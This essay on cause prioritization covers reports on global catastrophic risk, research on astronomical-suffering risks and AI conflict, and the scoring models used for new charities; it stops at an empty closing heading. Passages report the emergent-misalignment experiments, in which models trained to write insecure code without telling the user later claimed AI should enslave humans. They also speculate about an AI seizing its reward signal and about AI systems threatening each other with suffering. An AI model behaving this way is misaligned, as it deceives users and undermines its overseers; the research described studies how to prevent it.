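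The Global Priorities Project had a better explanation of why so few people were working on these risks. Every country benefits when one of them makes the world safer, so each has a reason to leave the job to others. Industry lobbies against regulation whose costs it would bear, while the people who would benefit are scattered or not yet born. 80,000 Hours looks for problems that are neglected for bad reasons like these.

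They recommended an independent review modeled on the Stern Review, which the British government had commissioned on the economics of climate change. They also wanted a government contact to whom scientists could report dangers anonymously, and compulsory insurance for risky research. Their only proposal specifically about AI was that governments should subsidize safe virtual environments so that developers would test new systems there by default. According to Grace, several people in policy had liked a draft, and one asked for printed copies to hand out at the office.

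The next report was *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), for the Global Challenges Foundation. It covered, for international policy makers, how different risks relate to one another, what could be done about them and who should do it. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not it threatens extinction. According to Gizmodo, the report set the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population and ranked AI below nuclear war and pandemics. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quoted a passage in which the most serious threats for the next five years were nuclear war and natural or engineered pandemics, while AI could cause "massive disruption" only "in the longer run." Covid-19 arrived within those five years, though it killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

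Journalists mostly reported one comparison, that a typical person was over five times more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016) put an American's annual chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* gave the suggested extinction risk behind the comparison as 0.1 percent a year, or perhaps 0.2 percent. That risk is a guess, whereas the crash figure can be based on counted deaths. If the true risk of extinction is 0.01 percent a year, the two dangers are about equal.

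Finland's foreign ministry paid for the third report, the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), meant for diplomats and international organizations. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and four colleagues included AI among the leading existential risks. They cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, but warned that the sample was small and perhaps biased. They thought a system more capable than people at every intellectual task might upset the balance between countries, or cause grave harm by accident if nobody had solved the technical problems first.

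To choose recommendations, the team collected 107 ideas from experts and scored the promising ones for how hard they would be to carry out, how much good they would do and how much money and effort was already going to them. These are the three factors again, in a different order. They took 17 ideas to the next round, then six, and ended with three:

- rules for research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight
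- international exercises to prepare for severe engineered pandemics
- more international attention to existential risk in general.

None of them was specifically about AI. The team had dropped ideas that mattered mainly to one research community. This may have ruled out much of AI safety, since most known problems were technical. A proposal for much more research funding reached the final six, but the team dropped it after feedback at a workshop.

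The third recommendation had the least evidence behind it. The team admitted that the UN could issue statements and set up an office for existential risk without any tangible result, but they thought persuading one senior official to take up the problem might justify the effort. They had already taught a session on existential risk as part of an eight-week course at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. This session is the clearest uptake of the 2017 report's ideas, but like the printed copies and the headlines, it is evidence of attention rather than of a change in government policy.

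### The end of the project

The project's one and a half full-time staff in 2014 cost about one salary plus a share of office rent and administration. The Future of Humanity Institute employed some of the people who worked on the project. Bowerman was about to cut back his hours to do outreach. Cotton-Barratt told Grace that some of the project's meetings would probably have happened without it, under another name.

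It is not clear why the project closed in 2016, but that arrangement let its researchers carry on without it. The 2017 report still came out under the project's name, and the Future of Humanity Institute then published it on its site. The Centre for Effective Altruism continued at least some of the work on methods, including its 2017 article on models of diminishing returns.

Cotton-Barratt had also hoped that universities would take up cause prioritization, because that would make the conclusions more respectable and attract people who wanted academic careers. The Global Priorities Institute did such research from 2018, but it does not seem to have taken over the work on AI. In its research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, it called AI "a new focus area for us."

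## The Foundational Research Institute: ranking causes by the suffering they could prevent

The Global Priorities Project counted extinction as a loss because it would end a future of enormous value. Brian Tomasik, who had been publishing essays on utilitarianism online since 2006, worried more about how much suffering that future would contain. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011), he argued that colonizing space would probably increase total suffering. He advised against opposing space colonization because many people care about it, but he wanted to make such a future good if it happens rather than ensure that it happens. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he began a Facebook poll in July 2013 to name what became the Foundational Research Institute, a new organization for research on future suffering.

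The institute settled its values before it compared any causes. Its researchers started from *suffering-focused ethics*, moral views that give special importance to preventing suffering, and asked which causes would prevent the most. On such a view, the donor's bednets matter more for the fevers and grief they prevent than for the years of life they add, which strengthens the case for helping the hens instead. But the institute soon turned to suffering on a much larger scale than either cause addresses. One published estimate is that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If even a tiny share of them suffered, the total suffering would exceed anything on Earth.

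### What counts as an s-risk

An *s-risk*, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. This is close to the definition in Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). An earlier Center on Long-Term Risk paper, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), instead required the suffering to be large compared with all the future suffering that people can expect to influence. A disaster a thousand times worse than Earth's whole history would meet the 2017 definition, but it might fail the 2016 one if people already expected something a million times worse.

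A future can contain an s-risk and still be mostly happy. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so humanity has kept most of its potential and the event is not an existential risk. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome:

- *Astronomical suffering*: a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and that fraction alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
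- *Net suffering*: at some point in time, more people have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones.
- *Pan-generational net suffering*: the miserable lives outnumber the happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and suffering and give them equal weight, might accept astronomical or net suffering if it led to much more happiness later, but they would always want to avoid pan-generational net suffering.

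DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks by cause into side effects of large projects, deliberate harm, and natural processes that nobody controls. Most of the institute's examples involve a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain is an efficient way to guide behavior. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth for research, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. They call the question of whether software can suffer a major uncertainty in their argument.

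### The value of one more point of survival

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the ranking of causes. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving. If it survives, the future has a 2 percent chance of containing 1,000 units of suffering and a 98 percent chance of containing 1 unit. If humanity dies out, there is no further suffering.

The average surviving future then contains 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 1 = 20.98 units of suffering. A program that raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent adds 0.01 × 20.98, or about 0.21 expected units. A program that cuts the share of terrible futures from 2 to 1.9 percent removes 0.8 × 0.001 × 999, or about 0.80 expected units. Someone who counts only suffering would fund the second program and consider the first mildly harmful.

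Now suppose every surviving future also holds 1,000 units of happiness. The ranking depends on how much happiness makes up for one unit of suffering, which Althaus and Gloor call the *normative exchange rate*. The table gives each program's value in units of happiness.

| Happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering | Survival up from 80% to 81% | Terrible futures down from 2% to 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
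| 1 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 100 | −11.0 | 79.9 |

With symmetric values, the survival program does twelve times as much good. At an exchange rate of 10, the two do about equal good. Above 48, the survival program does harm, because the average surviving future holds about 48 times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor state the general rule that reducing extinction risk is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is higher than one's exchange rate.

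Under this rule, two people with identical values can disagree about extinction because their forecasts differ. Some notable effective altruists had privately put the ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one, and with that forecast even someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 should want humanity to survive. Althaus and Gloor agreed that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering, if extreme forms of each count equally, but they thought a million to one was far too high. They argued that nobody has the evidence for such an extreme ratio, and that technology has so far made things worse for farm animals.

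### Steering AI away from the worst outcomes

The institute concluded that AI was the most important area to work on, though for different reasons from the Global Priorities Project. A 2016 article in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* list argues that a smarter-than-human AI should be better than people at preserving itself and its goals, so someone who wants to affect the very distant future should consider working on how AI turns out.

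AI also differs from other causes of extinction in that it may colonize space after killing everyone, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. A plague that killed everyone would leave nobody to spread suffering through space. Preventing an AI from killing everyone could therefore reduce suffering, while preventing such a plague mostly makes space colonization more likely.

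Other work to prevent extinction has mixed effects. Althaus and Gloor thought that a more stable world would probably improve both the chance of survival and the quality of the future. Disaster shelters might help humanity survive but make the future worse, if the survivors rebuilt with worse values and fiercer arms races. A 2018 article by the institute on *downside-focused* values, which are mainly about reducing bad things, likewise judged that reducing s-risks was probably more promising than work that mainly prevents extinction.

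Ordinary AI safety research addressed only part of the problem. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) divided bad outcomes into three groups. In the first, the builders give the AI the goals they want, but the goals are cruel or careless. A religious group might want to punish sinners, or the builders might give every living person a galaxy with no rules about what happens there. In the second, which he called *near misses*, careful builders make a mistake. They might tell the AI to fill the universe with beings in good conditions but describe the conditions wrongly, so that it creates as many miserable beings as possible. In the third, nobody controls the AI, and it causes suffering as a by-product of pursuing an unrelated goal.

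Funding AI safety research could increase suffering if the research brought an AI's goals close to human values but not all the way. Such a near miss could replace an indifferent AI with one that creates minds and gives them bad lives. Gloor therefore recommended first solving the problems that could lead to the worst near misses. He also proposed *fail-safe* measures to reduce the suffering an AI would cause if its builders lost control of it. One was a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks.

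Gloor also compared different ways an uncontrolled AI could fail. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to turn most of its resources into paperclips, whereas one whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip has no other use for its resources, so it can devote them to defenses, science and simulations, where the suffering would occur. Gloor thought that an AI built to maximize a reward signal might behave like the paperclip protector once it had seized control of the signal, so he considered safety work on such systems especially promising. The argument is ingenious but depends on several uncertain steps, and he himself noted that paperclip protectors might be easier to bargain with.

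Sotala and Gloor warned that if the backup goal were to reduce suffering, a rival AI could create suffering, or threaten to, to get its way. They also cited a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, never to give an AI a full description of what people value. A single reversed sign in its program could make such an AI pursue the opposite of those values, and without the description it would lack the information to work out what people would find worse than death.

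### Working with people who want humanity to survive

The institute argued that people focused on reducing suffering should cooperate with the survival program, even though it does harm on a suffering-only view, partly because both sides can gain from a deal. In the example, the extra point of survival adds 0.21 units of suffering. If the people working on survival also help to cut the share of terrible futures from 2 percent to 1.97 percent, they remove about 0.24 units. Suffering then falls slightly overall and the people working on survival still get their extra point, whereas opposing each other would waste effort on both sides.

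Moral uncertainty supports a similar conclusion. People who are unsure which moral view is right can imagine a parliament in which the plausible views have votes, an idea that Rethink Priorities later turned into a model for splitting a budget. Althaus and Gloor expected suffering reduction to get many votes. They added that uncertainty gives people who care strongly about suffering a reason to welcome some work on human survival, because survival leaves humanity time to reconsider.

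Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at the institute, proposed a stranger argument in 2017. It builds on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some decision theorists say that a player facing a close copy of themselves should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Oesterheld argued that if the universe is large enough, it contains many distant beings who reason much as people do but have other values. A person who promotes those beings' values here gains evidence that the beings are promoting that person's values, even though neither can affect the other.

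The institute's successor has published doubts about this. A 2024 post in its Research list suggests that a person's choices may correlate much more closely with the choices of beings who share their values than with those of beings who don't. If so, cooperating is weak evidence that anyone with different values will do the same. The author doubted that the idea should guide what humans or early AI systems do. The ordinary case for cooperation on Earth doesn't depend on this reasoning, since people here can talk to each other and see whether a deal holds.

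### From spreading values to preventing conflict

Gloor wrote in 2016 that the institute had already thought a great deal about spreading better values, such as concern for animals and unfamiliar kinds of minds. Its researchers later put more effort into studying conflict between AI systems. A threat works only if the target cares about the threatened harm, so a compassionate AI gives a ruthless rival a reason to threaten suffering. Spreading better values does not remove this problem and may make it worse.

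Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out ways to avoid such conflict, drawing on game theory, international relations and machine learning. The agenda was the background to the institute's change of name to the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. By then, the organization had moved to London and made Clifton its research director. Staff had collected over 600 ideas for the name, and they left out the word "suffering" because, the center explained, academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism. The center became an independent British charity at the end of 2021 and had to cut its budget in 2023 after a funding shortfall.

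In a 2022 series, Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni examined when capable AI systems would avoid war without outside help. They argued that such systems might still fight wars that both sides would regret, even though war destroys things both want. For example, two systems could each commit to a demand before learning what the other has done, and then find that the demands are incompatible. The three also argued that some systems might not regard a conflict as harmful to them, even if people did.

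One remedy is a *surrogate goal*. An AI adopts an extra goal that it didn't originally care about, in the hope that anyone who threatens it will target that goal. If they carry out the threat, they destroy something whose loss is harmless. Surrogate goals are a type of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to bargaining strategies that leaves every side better off whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two AI systems about to go to war might agree to simulate the war and divide the territory according to the result, so that the stronger side still gets what it would have won without either side having to fight.

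In a 2025 paper, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate a bad outcome. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player always prefers to use renegotiation. Each also gets at least its lowest payoff among the outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. The proof covers idealized programs, and later work at the center looked for reasons real systems might refuse to renegotiate. For example, an AI might expect renegotiation to encourage rivals to demand more.

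The center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* still covers conflict but adds motives for causing suffering outside it, such as spite, sadism and the desire to punish. In the original experiments on *emergent misalignment*, center researchers and outside colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in as many as half of cases, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the models had learned something about the character of whoever would write insecure code without saying so.

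Gloor had expected an uncontrolled AI to have no direct interest in sentient beings unless its design resembled a brain. But models that learn from human writing can pick up human malice, so deliberate cruelty by an AI is easier to take seriously than it was in 2016. The evidence for this malice is models' answers to questions, which do not show that a powerful system would keep such a motive and act on it.

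Center researchers also helped develop a countermeasure called *inoculation prompting*. During training, they instruct the model to show the unwanted trait, then remove that instruction for testing. In a toy case, the training examples were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model told during training that it always speaks Spanish learned to use capitals but still answered in English in testing. In 2026, the center reported that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait.

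In *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025), Niels Warncke, Maxime Riché and Daniel Tan argued that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risk. If they are right, people on every row of the table can support this work, making it the kind of project Sotala and Gloor had recommended looking for. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* announced a narrower focus on malevolent personas. It also described a new agenda on safe Pareto improvements, published in April, but said very limited capacity was holding that work back. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the center had sought just $400,000 in donations for its 2026 plans.

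### Does suffering deserve more weight than happiness?

Anyone who rejects the institute's values can reject its ranking, as the top row of the table shows. Classical utilitarians hold that 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. Sotala and Gloor list several intuitions against that symmetry, including that helping people who exist matters more than creating new happy people, that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and the Buddhist and Epicurean idea that happiness is the absence of suffering.

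Each view has a drawback. If creating a happy person is neutral, then creating a contented person and creating a blissful one leave the world equally good, although the blissful life seems better. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that philosophers have found it very hard to build an acceptable theory around this kind of neutrality. The view about torture gives it infinite weight relative to happiness, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture would outweigh any amount of happiness.

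A suffering-only view also implies that a painless end to all life would be better than almost any future. The center does not hold that view. In *About us*, it says only that happiness cannot "easily" outweigh extreme suffering, and it includes this belief in a framework of several values. It also relies on cooperation to rule out harming other people's projects. Cooperation is a good reason not to act on the suffering-only conclusion, but it does not make that conclusion less repugnant, and people who cannot accept it have a reason to choose a lower exchange rate. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025) considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the loss of positive value together, partly because reducing one of these risks may increase another.

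### Can anyone reduce an s-risk?

Some critics share the concern for suffering but doubt that the worst futures are likely, since many people want happiness and very few want suffering for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Carl Shulman that even a slight preference for kindness could make happiness outweigh suffering, if advanced civilizations can produce intense pleasure as efficiently as intense pain. They also cite a writer named West, who says that people are generally "not evil, just lazy." West argues that factory farms exist because they produce meat efficiently, and that people will abandon them if growing meat from cells becomes cheaper.

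The institute replied that indifference has been enough to cause large-scale suffering in the past. The same desire for efficiency produced factory farms, and in 2012 people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food. Althaus and Gloor added that things can go wrong in many separate ways, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If ten independent events each have a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening is 9.6 percent. But if each has a one-in-a-million chance, the combined chance is only about one in 100,000, and nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth.

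Althaus and Gloor argued that s-risks are tractable because avoiding a class of terrible futures should be easier than bringing about a nearly perfect one. That helps only if people know which actions make the terrible futures less likely. The example made reducing the risk from 2 percent to 1.9 percent look as concrete as raising the chance of survival by a percentage point, but no experiment could show that a program had achieved such a reduction. Althaus and Gloor also argued that s-risks are neglected because people prefer hopeful projects and avoid thinking about horrors. As with research on aging, though, people may also stay away because they doubt that anything useful can be done.

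In 2025 the center's researchers worked on how to tell when an intervention is robust enough to attempt, because many intuitive approaches could make s-risks worse. Much of that research remains private, so outsiders cannot check how well the center's own projects meet that standard.

A more basic challenge came from inside the organization. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé, proposes a rule for people who cannot say whether an action will make the far future better or worse. They should set aside the beneficiaries they are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. For the donor with the million dollars, that could mean ignoring the distant future and choosing between the children and the hens. The paper concludes that the rule favors helping in the near term over longtermism. The center still works on AI, and its researchers wrote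 in the same year that they were looking for interventions that seem good even given deep uncertainty about the long-term future.

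## Charity Entrepreneurship's weighted factor models

Charity Entrepreneurship, now part of Ambitious Impact, looks for projects that a pair of founders can start within months. It researches ideas for new charities, recruits people to run them, and provides training and seed money. By its own count, it has launched more than 50 charities since 2018.

Most ideas for new charities have no track record and little data behind them. Charity Entrepreneurship compared hundreds of them with a *weighted factor model*, a scoring table in which researchers rate each option on preset criteria, multiply each rating by a weight and add the results.

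### From 1,200 ideas to eight

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2019/2020* describes the group's plan for a year of research on four causes: animal welfare, mental health, family planning, and health and development policy. For each cause, the team would list about 300 ideas and narrow them in three rounds.

| Stage | Ideas | Time per idea | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing ideas | 1,200 | 5 minutes | 100 |
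| First sort | 1,200 | 20 minutes | 400 |
| Short reports | 120 | 2 hours | 240 |
| Full reports | 40 | 80 hours | 3,200 |

At the end, the team would write practical guides for the founders of eight charities: three for animals, two for health policy, two for family planning and one for mental health.

The team allotted more than four-fifths of its planned hours to the final 40 ideas, while 1,080 of the 1,200 got only the 20-minute sort. This was a sensible way to spend research time, but it meant that a good idea was most likely to be lost in the first sort, and nobody would find out. The team did not expect to research the low-ranked ideas further that year, though it did not rule them out permanently.

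### Four ways to judge an idea

In the first sort, researchers spent about five minutes on each of four methods. For the two-hour reports, they used only one method per cause because they thought half an hour on each of the four would add little to what they already had, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Prioritizing Ideas*.

| Method | What researchers do | Cause at the two-hour stage | Reason for the choice |
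|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted factor model | Score ideas on preset criteria | Animals | Divided experts, few hard data |
| Cost-effectiveness analysis | Estimate the good done per dollar | Mental health | Large expected differences between ideas |
| Expert view | Interview people who know the field | Family planning | Experts mostly agree |
| Informed consideration | Read widely, with no fixed procedure | Health policy | Too complex and varied for a rigid method |

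The 80-hour reports used all four methods again, with 20 hours for each, but the methods had no fixed weights in the verdict. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model*, the weighted factor model would generally count for between a quarter and a half. Cost-effectiveness analysis would count for more than 20 percent but probably no more than 33 percent. That leaves between about a sixth and just over half for the experts and the researchers' own judgment. This range is wide enough to change which idea wins, so a reader can't work out the verdict from the four results alone.

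The group had relied mainly on weighted factor models the year before. It added the other methods because each has different weaknesses, so an idea that does well on all four is less likely to have ranked highly because of one mistake.

A cost-effectiveness estimate comes closest to answering the group's question, but it is easy to get badly wrong. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* reports that GiveWell once found five errors in a published figure for deworming, which together overstated the treatment's cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 100.

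The group's biggest worry about these calculations was the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose ten ideas are equally good, but each estimate may be up to three times too high or too low. The idea with the highest estimate will look much better than the others only because it was overestimated the most. The more a researcher searches for the highest number, the more likely the top idea is to be worse than its estimate.

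### The four criteria

The weighted factor model has four main criteria, each with a long list of questions:

- *Strength of the idea* covers how the charity would bring about change, how good the evidence is, and what other people have estimated about its cost-effectiveness. Researchers count the randomized trials, for example, and look for critics.
- *Limiting factors* are whatever would stop the charity from growing, such as a lack of money, skilled staff or people left to help. This criterion also covers whether somebody else would do the work anyway.
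- *Execution difficulty* covers how hard the charity would be to found and run. Researchers ask whether it has powerful opponents and whether the founders could tell from month to month if it was working.
- *Externalities* are side effects, good or bad. A charity might put people off a whole cause, or produce evidence that other charities can use.

The amount of work depends on the stage. At the five-minute stage, a researcher rates each of the four criteria by intuition and adds the ratings. At the 20-hour stage, the researcher answers every question and explains every score.

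Because the team writes the questions beforehand, researchers have less room to favor an idea they already like. They are also less likely to check an awkward point for one idea and forget it for another. However, the fixed questions make the method inflexible. Charity Entrepreneurship admitted that researchers would spend hours on questions that hardly matter for a particular idea, and could miss a point that matters only for that idea. It also worried that few other people use the method in this formal way, perhaps for a good reason it didn't know about.

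### Putting the scores on one scale

One criterion may be in dollars, another in millions of people and a third in marks out of ten, so the team converts them to *z-scores*. A z-score shows how far an option is from the average of all the options, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the scores are spread):

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

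An average idea gets 0, and an idea one standard deviation above the average gets 1.

The conversion matters even when every criterion is already marked out of ten. In an invented example, researchers give a wide range of marks for scale, which has a weight of 0.4, but nearly always give four or five for tractability, which has a weight of 0.6.

| Idea | Scale | Tractability | Raw total | Total from z-scores |
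|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | −0.24 |
| B | 5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 3.4 | +0.24 |

A ranks first, with a raw total of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.0, even though it has the lowest mark for tractability, the criterion with the larger weight. Scale can change a total by 3.2 points because its marks run from 1 to 9, while tractability can change it by only 0.6 because its marks differ by just one. C would not overtake A until tractability had almost 90 percent of the weight.

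In z-scores, A is 1.22 standard deviations above average on scale and 1.22 below on tractability, so its total is 0.4 × 1.22 − 0.6 × 1.22 = −0.24. C is the reverse and comes first. (The spreadsheet formula that the group teaches uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives −0.20 and +0.20 and the same order.)

Whether C deserves to win depends on why the marks for tractability were so close together. If the researcher was too timid to use the whole scale, converting the marks to z-scores corrects the mistake. But if the three ideas really are about equally tractable, the conversion lets a trivial difference decide the ranking.

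Ambitious Impact's training guide contains an example of this. It teaches the method by choosing a novel for a short vacation. The three novels have reader ratings of 3.72, 3.79 and 3.81, a spread of 0.09 stars that few readers would notice. After the conversion, the highest- and lowest-rated novels are almost two standard deviations apart, on a criterion with 30 percent of the weight.

The totals also depend on which other ideas are in the table. Suppose the researcher adds a hopeless idea, D, with 5 for scale and 1 for tractability. D's low mark makes the other three look similar on tractability, so scale now decides their order. The new totals are 0.71 for A, 0.34 for B, −0.04 for C and −1.01 for D. A moves from last of three to first of four, although the researcher has learned nothing new about A, B or C. In a process that starts with 300 ideas and keeps the best, the order near the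 top can therefore depend on which bad ideas are still in the table.

### Sandboxing, and the problem of very large numbers

In a cost-effectiveness calculation, one very large number can dominate the result. An intervention that might help a billion animals can look excellent even if its chance of success is tiny, and the result then depends on a guess about that chance. A weighted factor model effectively caps how much each factor can add to the total, which Charity Entrepreneurship calls *sandboxing*.

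Z-scores partly limit the influence of extreme values. If 29 ideas would each help a thousand people and a 30th would help a billion, the 30th gets a z-score of about 5.3, and it would get almost the same score if it helped a trillion. Ambitious Impact often also caps z-scores at −2 and +2.

The group gives a good reason for the cap when researchers choose a country for a new charity. India and China have so many people that they would come first nearly every time, but a small charity may never reach most of India, so the extra hundreds of millions of people add little to what it can do. For some interventions, researchers instead replace each population with its logarithm, which turns a hundredfold difference into a fixed number of points. They can keep the full difference when size matters, as it does for a national law that would cover everyone.

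The cap does more harm when one factor really is enormous, as many people say scale is for AI risk. Suppose a model has four equally weighted factors, and an AI safety charity gets the maximum of 2 for scale but is one standard deviation below average on the other three. Its total is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, which is worse than an average idea. The total is the same whether the charity could affect a thousand or a million times as many people as its rivals. If it could affect a million times as many, but its other weaknesses make it a thousand times less likely to succeed, its expected value is still a thousand times higher than theirs.

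The argument about reach that justifies the cap for India doesn't apply here. A bednet charity has to reach each village, but a charity that helped prevent an AI catastrophe would benefit people it had never met.

The cap still has some merit. In the donor's example at the start, the choice between AI safety research and bednets depended on a number that nobody could measure, so a ranking based on it would mostly be a ranking of guesses. Sandboxing protects researchers from a wrong guess but gives up most of the benefit of a right one. Charity Entrepreneurship recognized this drawback and named attention to scope as an advantage of cost-effectiveness analysis. It warned that other methods may fail to show that a charity with room to grow a thousand times larger could be a thousand times more important.

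### Weights, overlaps and sums

The choice of weights can matter as much as the evidence. In the example with A, B and C, idea C comes first only if tractability has more than half the weight. If two researchers agreed on every mark, but one gave tractability a weight of 45 percent and the other 55 percent, they would recommend different charities. The group conceded that readers may struggle to find out where a weight came from.

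Charity Entrepreneurship hoped to improve the method by checking which criteria best predicted its final recommendations. This could show which questions save time, but not whether the weights are right, because the model already accounts for up to half of each recommendation. A better test would compare the old scores with what the charities went on to achieve, though it would still leave out the ideas that the team rejected.

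Several of the questions also overlap. Researchers ask about past successes when they score the strength of the idea, and about past failures and other groups' success rates when they score execution difficulty, so a field with a bad record can lose points under both criteria for the same reason. Wiblin had warned of this kind of double counting in the three-factor framework. The four methods overlap too, because cost-effectiveness estimates are both a separate method and part of the weighted factor model.

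A deeper problem is that the model adds factors that often multiply in reality. A campaign for a tobacco tax does little good if the government never passes the tax. Suppose one campaign scores 10 for the value of the tax and 0 for its chance of passing, while another scores 5 for each. With equal weights, both average 5. Multiplying the scores gives 0 for the first and 25 for the second, which is closer to the truth.

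Adding scores makes sense for some criteria. If a charity's research also helps other charities, for example, that is a benefit on top of its main work. But a charity needs evidence, staff and money together, so high scores for two of them can't make up for a lack of the third. Founders Pledge multiplied its factors instead of adding them.

Logarithms partly solve this problem, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. This is why 80,000 Hours can add its logarithmic scores for scale, neglectedness and solvability. But converting each logarithm to a z-score divides it by that criterion's standard deviation, so the sum no longer corresponds to the product unless the weights happen to reverse the division.

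### Four causes without a ranking

Within one cause, the team could compare ideas without deciding how much a hen's welfare counts against a child's. Z-scores do not help with that decision, because each one measures an idea only against others in the same table. An animal charity idea one standard deviation above its table's average may do far more or far less good than a mental health idea one standard deviation above the average in its own table.

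Some entrepreneurs and donors asked how the causes compared. Charity Entrepreneurship responded with a color-coded table of the four causes and a list of strengths and weaknesses, some of which appear below.

| Cause | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Measures well-being directly | Uncertain cost-effectiveness next to top global health programs |
| Family planning | Strong funding from outside effective altruism | Value depends on unsolved questions in population ethics |
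| Animals | Extremely high cost-effectiveness in simple estimates | Very little evidence compared with the other causes |
| Health policy | Perhaps the most cost-effective work for humans, in simple estimates | High chance that a charity achieves little or nothing |

Charity Entrepreneurship did not rank causes. It said that a reliable comparison would need too many assumptions about ethics and about what counts as good evidence, and that most founders and donors already had a cause in mind.

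A ranking would have been hard to defend because the two causes with the highest simple estimates in the table, animals and health policy, are also the ones where success is most in doubt. Donors would choose one of them if they trust the estimates, but might choose neither if they want solid evidence. A weighted total would have settled that choice through its weights without showing it to donors.

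The same conflict appears between individual charities. Among the animal ideas, improving oxygen levels in fish farms' water was the most cost-effective direct intervention the team had measured, but a new charity would first have to find the best level, which differs between species. Before Charity Entrepreneurship existed, Charity Science had chosen text-message reminders about vaccinations. That idea offered quick feedback and could grow, but seemed unlikely to match GiveWell's best charities.

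### Fewer weights in the final decision

Ambitious Impact still uses weighted factor models, but one of their main purposes is now to rank countries for an idea that researchers have already studied. For a charity that would campaign for limits on salt in food, the team looked for countries with a lot of heart disease, high salt consumption and few existing policies. Ambitious Impact treats the resulting list as a starting point for talking to people who know the countries.

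Country statistics suit the method better than intuitive scores do, but some are missing. Researchers replace a missing figure with a z-score of 0, in effect treating the country as average. A country with poor data on health may have worse health than average.

To make the final choice between charity ideas, the researchers use a spreadsheet with no weights and no total. For each idea, they record how much good it might do, how speculative the cost-effectiveness estimate is, what experts think, what could go wrong and what remains uncertain. The group recommends this simpler spreadsheet when there are 15 options rather than 100, when researchers have no other tool for an important decision, or when a single number would leave out valuable information.

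This avoids most of the problems with adding and weighting, since nobody has to treat a point of evidence as equal to a point of scale. But it also gives less protection against favoritism, because two people can read the same spreadsheet and choose different charities without either having to state a weight that the other could challenge.

The group has also changed how it measures animal welfare. In October 2024, Ambitious Impact (2024) announced *suffering-adjusted days*, which count days in pain, adjusted for the pain's intensity, the chance that the animal is sentient and how much it can feel. One suffering-adjusted day equals one day of "disabling" pain for one person. In 2026 the group published a revised version and a public site for its methods, according to its *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*.

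A larger change came with a program only for animal charities, due to start in February 2027. Previously, the researchers had mostly given founders a specific intervention to carry out. Ambitious Impact's *AIM's new approach to incubating for the animals* explains that for this program they set out to assess more than 100 "frontier problems" and leave most founders to find the solution. One such problem is the killing of day-old male chicks in Asia, where large egg producers have not adopted the European technology for identifying males before they hatch.

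The researchers score each problem on the scale of possible impact, the economics, the evidence, who would help or resist, and whether several solutions already look worth trying. After the eight-week program, founders get three paid months to test solutions before they ask for seed money.

The group's reason is that animal welfare has few well-tested interventions that nobody is already pursuing. The old criteria could have worked against a founder who hadn't chosen a solution, because the founder would have had no evidence that it works and no clear idea of its cost. Under the new process, the group accepts more uncertainty at the start and relies on the three months to remove some of it.

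### Why the group stayed out of AI safety

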